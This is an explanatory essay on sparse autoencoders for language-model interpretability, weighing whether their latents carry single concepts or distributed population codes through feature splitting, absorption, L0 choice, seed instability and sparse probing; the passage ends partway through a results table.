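# Whether sparse autoencoder features are unit-level concepts or distributed population codes

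## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what it means for a unit to carry a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a list of thousands or even millions. Many of the parts respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, and researchers commonly label each part and assume that it stands for the concept named. This is sometimes correct, but other concepts can only be read from several parts together, roughly as neuroscientists read the direction of an arm movement from many brain cells at once.

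### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total that builds up from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) illustrates one such step with the name "Michael Jordan". Rows of the layer's first weight matrix detect "Michael", "Jordan" and the two together, the second matrix supplies a vector for "plays basketball", and the layer adds its output to the vector it received.

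The example takes for granted that "plays basketball" is a direction in the space of activations, which one layer can add and a later layer can look for. Put generally, this is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. Under linear representation, the activation $f(\ell)$ for a text $\ell$ is

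$$f(\ell) = z_1(\ell)\,a_1 + z_2(\ell)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(\ell)\,a_m$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts, $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is a fixed vector for that concept. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each concept has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation comes out close to $z_i(\ell)$.

Here $m$ need not be smaller than $d$, the number of dimensions. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes an ideal that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022, an image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as the color red or a dog's snout. Neurons in language models mostly do not behave like that; many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that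 are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, since a probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present. The interference is tolerable if few concepts are present at once.

The number of neurons needed to represent $m$ concepts depends on how many are present at once and how they are read. Garg and colleagues assume that at most $k$ concepts are present in any text. A non-linear method can then recover them from a number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. Linear probes need at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ neurons, and on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed for non-linear recovery and roughly quadruples the neurons needed for linear probes, though in both cases $m$ can be exponentially large in the number of neurons $d$. For concepts that are either present or absent, the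 lower bound for linear probes still holds when the probe also has a bias and an activation function, as each SAE unit does.

The hypothesis is ambiguous in a way that directly affects what an SAE unit can stand for. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), concedes that his group's earlier definition conflated the claim that each concept is one-dimensional with the claim that concepts behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks linear behavior is the more fundamental property, and a concept whose values lie on a circle can have it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write this more general case as a sum of points, each taken from one of a few manifolds (curved, low-dimensional sets of activations). When every manifold is a straight ray, the sum reduces to the formula above.

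### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE starts from the activations and searches for the vectors. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, lightly adapted, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries and $z$ is a vector with $m$ entries, where $m$ is now the number of units in the SAE and usually far exceeds $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns; the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns. The bias $b_{pre}$ recenters the data, $b_{enc}$ shifts each unit's reading up or down, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The classic loss, which training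 makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$.

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, the SAE's unit. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both this unit and the concept it supposedly matches, which makes it hard to ask whether the two do match. A latent reads the activation along its row of $W_{enc}$ and writes to the reconstruction along its column of $W_{dec}$, called its decoder direction. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. The reading and writing directions can differ. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the vectors of different concepts are strongly correlated, yet every concept is still recoverable because the probe that reads each concept is nearly perpendicular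 to the *other* concepts' vectors.

Doubling the length of a decoder direction while halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training could therefore lower the penalty on activations without making them sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions. To prevent this, implementations often fix the length of the decoder columns, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

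The common types of SAE differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

- L1 is the loss above: every bit of activation costs something, so weak latents fall to zero.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, $K$ per input on average, so one input can use more latents than another.
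- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes anything below it.
- Matryoshka takes one of these rules, usually BatchTopK, and trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of latents has to reconstruct the input without help from the rest.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes JumpReLU's on-off behavior as near-binary. The switch is sharp, but the activation still varies above the threshold, and that variation can carry information. L0 is the number of latents active on one input, whichever activation function is used.

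None of these losses includes a term for concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues list what the training encourages (more latents than dimensions, nearly perpendicular decoder directions, few latents active at a time) and argue that these conditions are at most necessary, not sufficient, for a match with human concepts. The data can also rule out a match. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

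### The cell for one thing, and the population

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a unit interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Anthropic's researchers divide that correspondence into two measurable properties: specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity, the chance that the latent fires when the concept is present. A unit-level concept, one that a single latent carries alone, needs both. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" but misses a third of all Tuesdays is specific but not sensitive, and something else in the SAE has to account for the missing third.

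Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity, because one first has to find every occurrence of the concept. The Anthropic team ran an experiment that they ask readers to treat like a lab-meeting report. They had a language model rate 160,000 text snippets for each of four concepts, but one concept proved too rare to use. They found that the latents did not quite fit the loose concepts the team had attached to them, and saw some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic.

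Neuroscientists have argued for half a century over whether single neurons or populations of neurons carry concepts. The "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to only one person or concept, began as a joke. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who removed a patient's memory of his mother by cutting out the responsible cells, and then moved on to grandmothers. Researchers found the nearest real example in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 responded to different views of the same person, animal, building or object. One unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress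 Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all for the rest of the 87 pictures shown.

They did not claim one cell per concept, and one of their reasons also applies to SAEs. A session lasted about half an hour, and if a search that short finds a picture that activates a cell, the cell probably responds to other pictures that nobody tested. A later study of 432 neurons in the human hippocampus and amygdala, *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons* (2015), supports this. The average fraction of objects encoded was 26%, and more neurons encoded several objects than encoded only one. Researchers usually label an SAE latent from the texts that activate it most, so they can also miss other things it responds to.

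At the other end is the population code, in which the value of a variable comes from the joint activity of many units. The standard example is the motor cortex. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, recorded single cells while monkeys moved an arm in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. In 241 of the 323 cells that they studied in detail, firing varied in an orderly way with the direction. It peaked at a preferred direction and fell off gradually on either side. A plot of a unit's activity against the value of a variable, here the direction of movement, is its tuning curve, and for cells like these a cosine describes it well:

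$$r = b + c \cos\theta$$

where $r$ is the firing rate, $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, $b$ is a baseline and $c$ is the depth of the tuning. One such cell cannot give the direction. A movement 40 degrees to the left of the preferred direction and one 40 degrees to the right produce the same rate. Many cells with different preferences can give it: as *Spaces in the Brain* explains, one weights each cell's preferred direction by its response and adds the vectors up, and the sum, called the population vector, points along the movement.

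*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) uses "population code" in a strict sense, for units that cooperate to represent a single input, not for differently tuned units that merely divide the inputs among themselves. An SAE's latents can do either. Seven latents could divide up the week by each firing on a different day, or three could encode Tuesday jointly by all firing on it, in proportions that differ from Monday's.

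### What each reading predicts

If a single latent carries a concept, a threshold on its activation should detect the concept about as well as any combination of latents from the same SAE. If the code is distributed, one latent will detect only some of the cases or confuse neighboring values, and accuracy should rise as more latents are added. The comparison has to stay inside one SAE because, as Peng and colleagues observe, a reconstruction holds less information than the activation it came from, so a detector trained on the raw activations can beat the SAE whether the concept is carried by one latent or many.

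Steering means changing an activation during a run and observing the output. If a concept is unit-level, increasing its latent should make the output show more of that concept and change little else. Bhalla and colleagues expect this to fail for a concept on a curved manifold, because one decoder direction matches only a small part of the curve. Steering along that direction moves the activation off the manifold, so a coherent change requires adjusting several latents together.

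The two readings also predict different results when researchers retrain the SAE from another random start. If the latents correspond to particular directions in the model, retraining should recover the same latents. If they cover a curve, it may not, since many different sets of latents can cover a curve equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the instability that others have reported (Chiaburu and colleagues cite five recent papers on unstable or fragile latents), though so far they have argued for this rather than measured it. Retraining is the weakest of the three tests, because concepts that always occur together would make latents unstable even without a manifold, and a circle on which the data bunch at seven points could yield the same seven latents every time.

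### Three questions, and a case where the answers differ

How the model represents a concept, how the SAE encodes that representation, and what the model's later layers use are separate questions. For example, in 2024 Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Bhalla and colleagues found the days arranged along a cyclic curve in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and trained SAEs on that layer. They then sampled points in the space around the curve and marked which SAE latent fired most strongly at each. The regions where the same latent fired most strongly corresponded to single days.

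In an idealized version, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, and each day has one latent whose decoder direction points at it. The reconstruction is perfect. Every latent is fully specific and fully sensitive, so "Monday" is a unit-level concept in this SAE. But no latent activation encodes the fact that Monday is next to Tuesday. That fact is encoded in the angles between the decoder directions, which can be seen only by looking at the latents as a group. Steering also reveals it. Adding Monday's decoder direction to a Wednesday activation at the same strength produces a vector that points at Tuesday, with about 1.25 times the normal length.

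The SAE may also have a separate latent for the category "days of the week". Neuronpedia, a public catalog of latents, lists one in the small language model GPT-2 that an automatic labeler described as "mentions of days of the week". A second labeler described the same latent as responding to the word "week" and related time references, so its label is not quite settled.

Later layers might compute "two days from Monday" by rotating through an angle on the circle, or they might use seven separate directions and ignore the circular arrangement. The circle and the seven latents are consistent with both possibilities. Distinguishing them requires changing the activation along the circle while the model is doing the sum and checking whether the answer changes to the day that the angle predicts.

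## How one concept is divided among several latents

The researcher chooses how many latents an SAE has, and that choice changes what the latents stand for. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described this effect, called feature splitting, in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of their examples. A small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, which fired on letters, on digits and on encoded ASCII text. A latent for mathematical text in general likewise split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

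Splitting a concept among several latents does not always cause problems. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a token in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one SAE, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants to detect tokens starting with the letter in either case can monitor both latents.

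To count such splits, they picked the *k* most useful latents for a letter, trained a linear classifier on only those latents and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (which Anthropic's researchers call specificity and sensitivity). They recorded a split whenever adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised F1 sharply for "L" but hardly at all for "N". Sparser SAEs had more splits. These splits don't resemble a population code, because each "L" latent fires on its own cases and the ratio between their activations carries no information.

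### How a special case absorbs a general concept

In a more awkward kind of splitting, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some tokens that have the concept. For example, the word "short" never occurs without the more general concept "starts with S". Let the perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the model's directions for "starts with S" and "short". A token such as "snake" then contributes $f_1$, and "short" contributes $f_1 + f_2$.

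Chanin and colleagues consider a family of two-latent SAEs that differ only in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = z_1 f_1 + z_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1)$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent has its own concept. As $\delta$ grows, part of the general direction moves into the decoder direction of the "short" latent, and the encoder of the general latent learns to subtract "short". On "snake", $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the reconstruction is $f_1$. On "short", $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, which gives

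$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sparsity cost changes. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other token that starts with S, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

and it falls steadily until $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short" at all.

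Suppose a quarter of all tokens start with S and "short" makes up 5% of all tokens. With separate latents, the sparsity penalty is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$. With full absorption, it is $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$, a sixth less for the same reconstruction. The derivation allows the decoder direction of the "short" latent to grow to a length of about 1.41, which many implementations forbid. If the length stays at 1, the latent has to fire at 1.41 instead, and the penalty is about 0.27, still below 0.30.

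Trained SAEs did the same in simulations with four concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. When Chanin and colleagues made one concept (the special case) occur only together with another (the general concept), the SAE absorbed the general concept but represented the two unrelated concepts correctly. Absorption is often partial. In a run where the general concept varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the special case was also present, and did not fire when the general concept was weak. When the special case appeared on its own 5% of the time, the general concept's latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

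### Absorption in trained language models

In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear probe finds for "starts with S" (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular), about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

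Chanin and colleagues then gave the model a spelling task and removed latents one at a time. For the word "short", removing latent 1085 hurt the correct answer far more than removing any other latent. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once they had taken the S component out of its decoder direction, so the model was getting the first letter from a latent that people would label "short".

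Their absorption rate measures how often cases like this occur. They collect tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no latent for that letter activates, and estimate how much each remaining latent affects the spelling. They count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe direction and its effect is clearly larger than the second largest. The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

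Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, with no obvious pattern across layers. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

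The concept "starts with S" looks distributed in this SAE because detecting it requires combining latent 6510 with latents for particular words. In the model's activations, the linear probe detects it along one direction, and no SAE latent matched the probe's score. The sparsity penalty caused the SAE to divide the concept, so absorption shows that the latent is a badly chosen unit and is not evidence that the model uses a population code.

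Matryoshka training, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, targets the incentive for absorption. Its first, small group of latents must reconstruct the input without the others. Suppose that this group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", the group can supply only $(1-\delta) f_1$, so absorption now adds $\delta^2$ to the group's squared error while reducing the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The sum $\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$ is smallest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. The four-concept simulations used $\lambda = 0.00003$, which would give $\delta = 0.000015$, or almost no absorption.

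The remedy protects the general latent only if the special one falls into a different group. The first group is also a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs blend concepts that tend to occur together.

### Larger dictionaries add latents and combine old ones

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE merely splits a smaller SAE's latents into finer ones. They used SAE stitching, moving latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one to see whether the reconstruction improved. They call a latent novel if adding it lowers the error, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Reconstruction latents raise the error when added because they duplicate information already there, so they have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

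Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE of 768 latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it fired, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues call such smaller SAEs incomplete because they miss something that the larger ones capture.

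Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE resembled *several* latents in the smaller one, the reverse of splitting. The paper illustrates this with three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one per color and one per shape, so that two fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one per combination, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favors the nine-latent solution, even if the network represents color and shape separately.

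Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine several concepts by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The units for the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words that start with "R". The meta-SAE's units resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and replacing them with those latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic.

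The result is suggestive but incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to match these descriptions to the right latent out of five, it succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A composite latent can also still carry a concept alone. If the Einstein latent fires on Einstein every time and on nothing else, it passes the test for a unit-level concept however many parts its decoder direction has. Stitching and meta-SAEs undermine the idea of one correct list of units, but they do not show that any single variable needs several units to express its value.

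### What happens when L0 is wrong

Researchers also choose how many latents may fire at once, usually by comparing reconstruction errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that reconstruction error is a poor guide, because an SAE allowed too few active latents reconstructs better if it mixes concepts.

Mixing two concepts that often occur together into one latent can reduce the average reconstruction error. Suppose that concept A is present in 60% of the cases where concept B is present, and that the sparsity limit allows only B's latent to fire. If B's decoder direction is pure, the average squared error is 0.6. If it also contains 0.6 of A's direction, the latent reconstructs none of these inputs exactly, but the average error falls to $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$.

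In their smallest simulation, five concepts each occurred 40% of the time, so two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The other four concepts were all correlated with the fifth, and each of their latents took on some of it. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative amount, presumably because the SAE's bias already adds an average amount of the fifth concept to every reconstruction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry would similarly contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter concept if the two were negatively correlated.

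A larger simulation had 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Every latent in the trained SAE was affected by mixing. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct. Training found the correct latents when L0 started too high and was lowered, but not when it started too low, even after L0 had reached the correct value.

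Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest watching the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when latents share components. In their simulations, it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where small groups of latents were best at detecting known concepts. Public SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, since the similarity for Gemma barely changes over a wide range of L0. In one layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some concepts and too low for others.

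A concept spread over many latents in this way would pass a naive test for distribution, because several latents together would detect it better than any single one. Raising L0 is the obvious check. If one latent then captures the concept, it was not a population code.

### Atoms that should survive a change of dictionary

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a way to tell good units from bad ones. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with at most $K$ concepts active in any text. They prove that if texts combine the concepts freely enough, the underlying dictionary is unique in a strong sense. A smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many units at once. They call the members of the unique dictionary atoms.

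No SAE is large enough to hold all the atoms, so their second theorem concerns SAEs that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active and $T(m)$ the sum of these probabilities over all atoms rarer than the $m$-th most common. An SAE with $m$ latents, a suitable L0 and a low enough error recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. Common atoms come first, and larger SAEs should keep them while adding rarer ones. A latent that disappears when the dictionary grows, and never returns, is therefore a poor candidate for an atom. As the theory's proponents acknowledge, the guarantee is weak: it may cover a shrinking fraction of the latents as the SAE grows, although their simulations recovered many more.

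They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the shared portion never exceeded 15%.

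The most relevant test concerned general concepts and their special cases. The theory predicts that a general latent may break up as an SAE grows and then come back. For inputs that begin with "a", the best general latent fired on these shares of four subgroups:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
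| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the general "a" direction. This is absorption or something very close to it. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest. They infer that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, and this agrees well with the L0 simulations.

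That appears to conflict with the finding that absorption gets worse in wider SAEs. However, the two groups studied different things. Chanin and colleagues used activations at single tokens and dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their SAEs may fall in the range where the dip occurs. The theories also differ in their assumptions about strength. In the absorption proof, both concepts always have strength 1. Peng and colleagues let a special case be stronger than its general concept, and full absorption would then require the general latent to have a negative activation, which an SAE does not allow. Testing the prediction on the residual stream, which they name as the next step, would help show which assumption fits.

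If it holds there too, many divided concepts are unit-level concepts that need a larger dictionary and a higher L0. Joint codes would still exist. Peng and colleagues report that small sets of latents recover the manifolds for dates and colors, and argue that atoms with correlated activations can produce such shapes.

### How much depends on the random start

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents, and two SAEs with 131,000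 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the mismatch between seeds, because longer training and lower L0 increase absorption but also make the seeds agree better. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared.

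When a latent in one SAE has no match in another, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have described the same region of activation space with different directions. Only the second possibility suggests a joint code. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent's decoder direction had a similar counterpart in the other SAEs. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either almost every time or, in a smaller group, almost never.

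The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39% of their labels mentioned "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Individually, they also mattered less, since removing four times as many of them still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did. However, the unstable latents had structure in common across SAEs. A classifier trained to recognize them from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, and their directions spanned nearly the same subspace in both. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the seed often determines which directions an SAE learns within a shared region.

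Of all the work on divided concepts, this result comes closest to what a population code predicts, because the group is reproducible but its members are not. It also supplies part of the measurement that Bhalla and colleagues lacked when they proposed manifolds as a source of instability. However, the shared subspace takes up around 60% of the activation space by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of dimension, whereas a circle would need only two dimensions, and nobody has tied the subspace to a named variable. Gerasimov and colleagues also produced the same pattern with synthetic data that contained individual concepts crowded into few dimensions. The SAEs recovered the subspace but did not converge on the concepts. A reproducible subspace is therefore compatible with both a joint code and separate concepts that the SAE fails to pull apart.

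### Structure over time

An SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one per token, so it treats each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that the latents at one position are independent of those at the next, and that the number of concepts needed stays about the same throughout a text. Neither assumption held in the language models they examined. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and the number of dimensions along which activations varied grew steadily with position.

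A fixed L0 may then be enough early in a text but too low later. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as there are latents allowed to fire, and the SAE still reconstructs them well, then some neighboring activations must use different sets of latents. They see feature splitting as a likely symptom of this. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts as much of an activation as it can from the preceding text, then applies a sparse code only to the remainder.

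Time cannot be the whole explanation, because absorption appears in simulations with independent inputs. The proof also does not involve time. It compares a budget with a number of dimensions, and context matters because it raises that number. A circle of weekdays adds only one local dimension, so a shortage would divide it only if the other concepts in the activation had already used most of the budget. A manifold's curvature can also cause splitting, even when the budget is ample, by making it worthwhile to tile the curve with several latents.

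## How many latents it takes to detect or change a concept

Some concepts, such as a mention of a living room, are either present in a text or absent. For these, researchers can measure how well one latent detects the concept, then add a second and a third to see whether detection improves. It usually does. A population code could explain the improvement, but so could several ordinary causes.

### Detection, separation and approximation

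Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a latent. Latent $i$ fires on the region $N_i$, and a group $M$ of latents picks out the inputs on which all its members fire:

$$N_i = \{x : z_i(x) > 0\}, \qquad \theta_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

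They define three claims about a concept $C$, each stronger than the one before. Detection requires only that every latent in the group fires on every case of $C$, so a latent that fires on everything detects every concept. Separation also requires that, on every other input in the data, at least one latent in the group stays silent. In the terms used earlier, detection is perfect sensitivity, and separation adds perfect specificity. Approximation applies both conditions to the whole space of activations, including regions with no data, and allows a total error of up to $\varepsilon$.

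In an SAE with a ReLU, a latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Whether one latent can separate a concept therefore depends on where the other inputs lie. Let $D$ be all the data outside $C$, let $\mathrm{conv}$ stand for the convex hull (the smallest region that contains a set and every straight line between its points), and let the overline add a set's limit points. Zhang and colleagues prove that separation is possible exactly when

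$$\text{one latent: } \mathrm{conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{conv}(D)} = \varnothing \qquad\quad \text{a group: } \mathrm{conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

Suppose the inputs are water temperatures on a line and $C$ is "lukewarm". A single threshold cannot exclude both cold and hot water, but two latents can if one fires above 30 degrees and the other below 40, because both fire only between those temperatures. If $C$ is "cold or hot", no group works, because latents that all fire for both cold and hot water also all fire for the lukewarm water in between.

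A group of latents can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept fills a convex region, apart from differences of zero probability. Each latent adds one flat side to the approximation. For a smooth convex region with $r$ dimensions, the error with $m$ latents shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 21. All these theorems concern latents that could exist, and training may not find them.

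Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic two-dimensional data in which some concepts were surrounded by others. For one surrounded concept, the best single latent in a ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887, because a single latent can't separate a concept from others on every side. One SAE also needed several latents for a concept at the edge of the data, which one latent could have separated perfectly. Its best latent reached only 0.475 and three together reached 0.996, because training had put the boundaries in the wrong places.

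They repeated the test on ten classes of photographs and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. In ReLU SAEs, 13 of these 15 concepts scored best with more than one latent. When TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK latent gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15. Those single latents still depend on others, because a TopK latent fires only if its activation is among the k largest. The other latents therefore help determine which inputs it fires on.

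A drawback of counting latents this way is that every latent in the group must fire. For example, the latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" never fire on the same token, so their overlap is empty. In very sparse SAEs, adding latents typically lowered the score for this reason.

### Sparse probing

A trained classifier can add up evidence from latents that fire on different cases. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built such classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing basketball players from their names or front-page headlines from their wording. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text, took the activation at the last token and passed it through an SAE. They then ranked the latents by

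$$s_i = \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-} \right|$$

where $\bar{z}_i^{\,+}$ is the average activation of latent $i$ on texts with the concept and $\bar{z}_i^{\,-}$ its average on texts without it. The *k* highest-ranked latents became the inputs to a logistic regression. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

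For each task, they also looked for the best single latent among the top 128, and had GPT-4o label it from the texts that activated it:

| Task | AUC of the best latent | Label of that latent |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | rooms in a house, especially living rooms |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | basketball teams and players |
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | references to female individuals |
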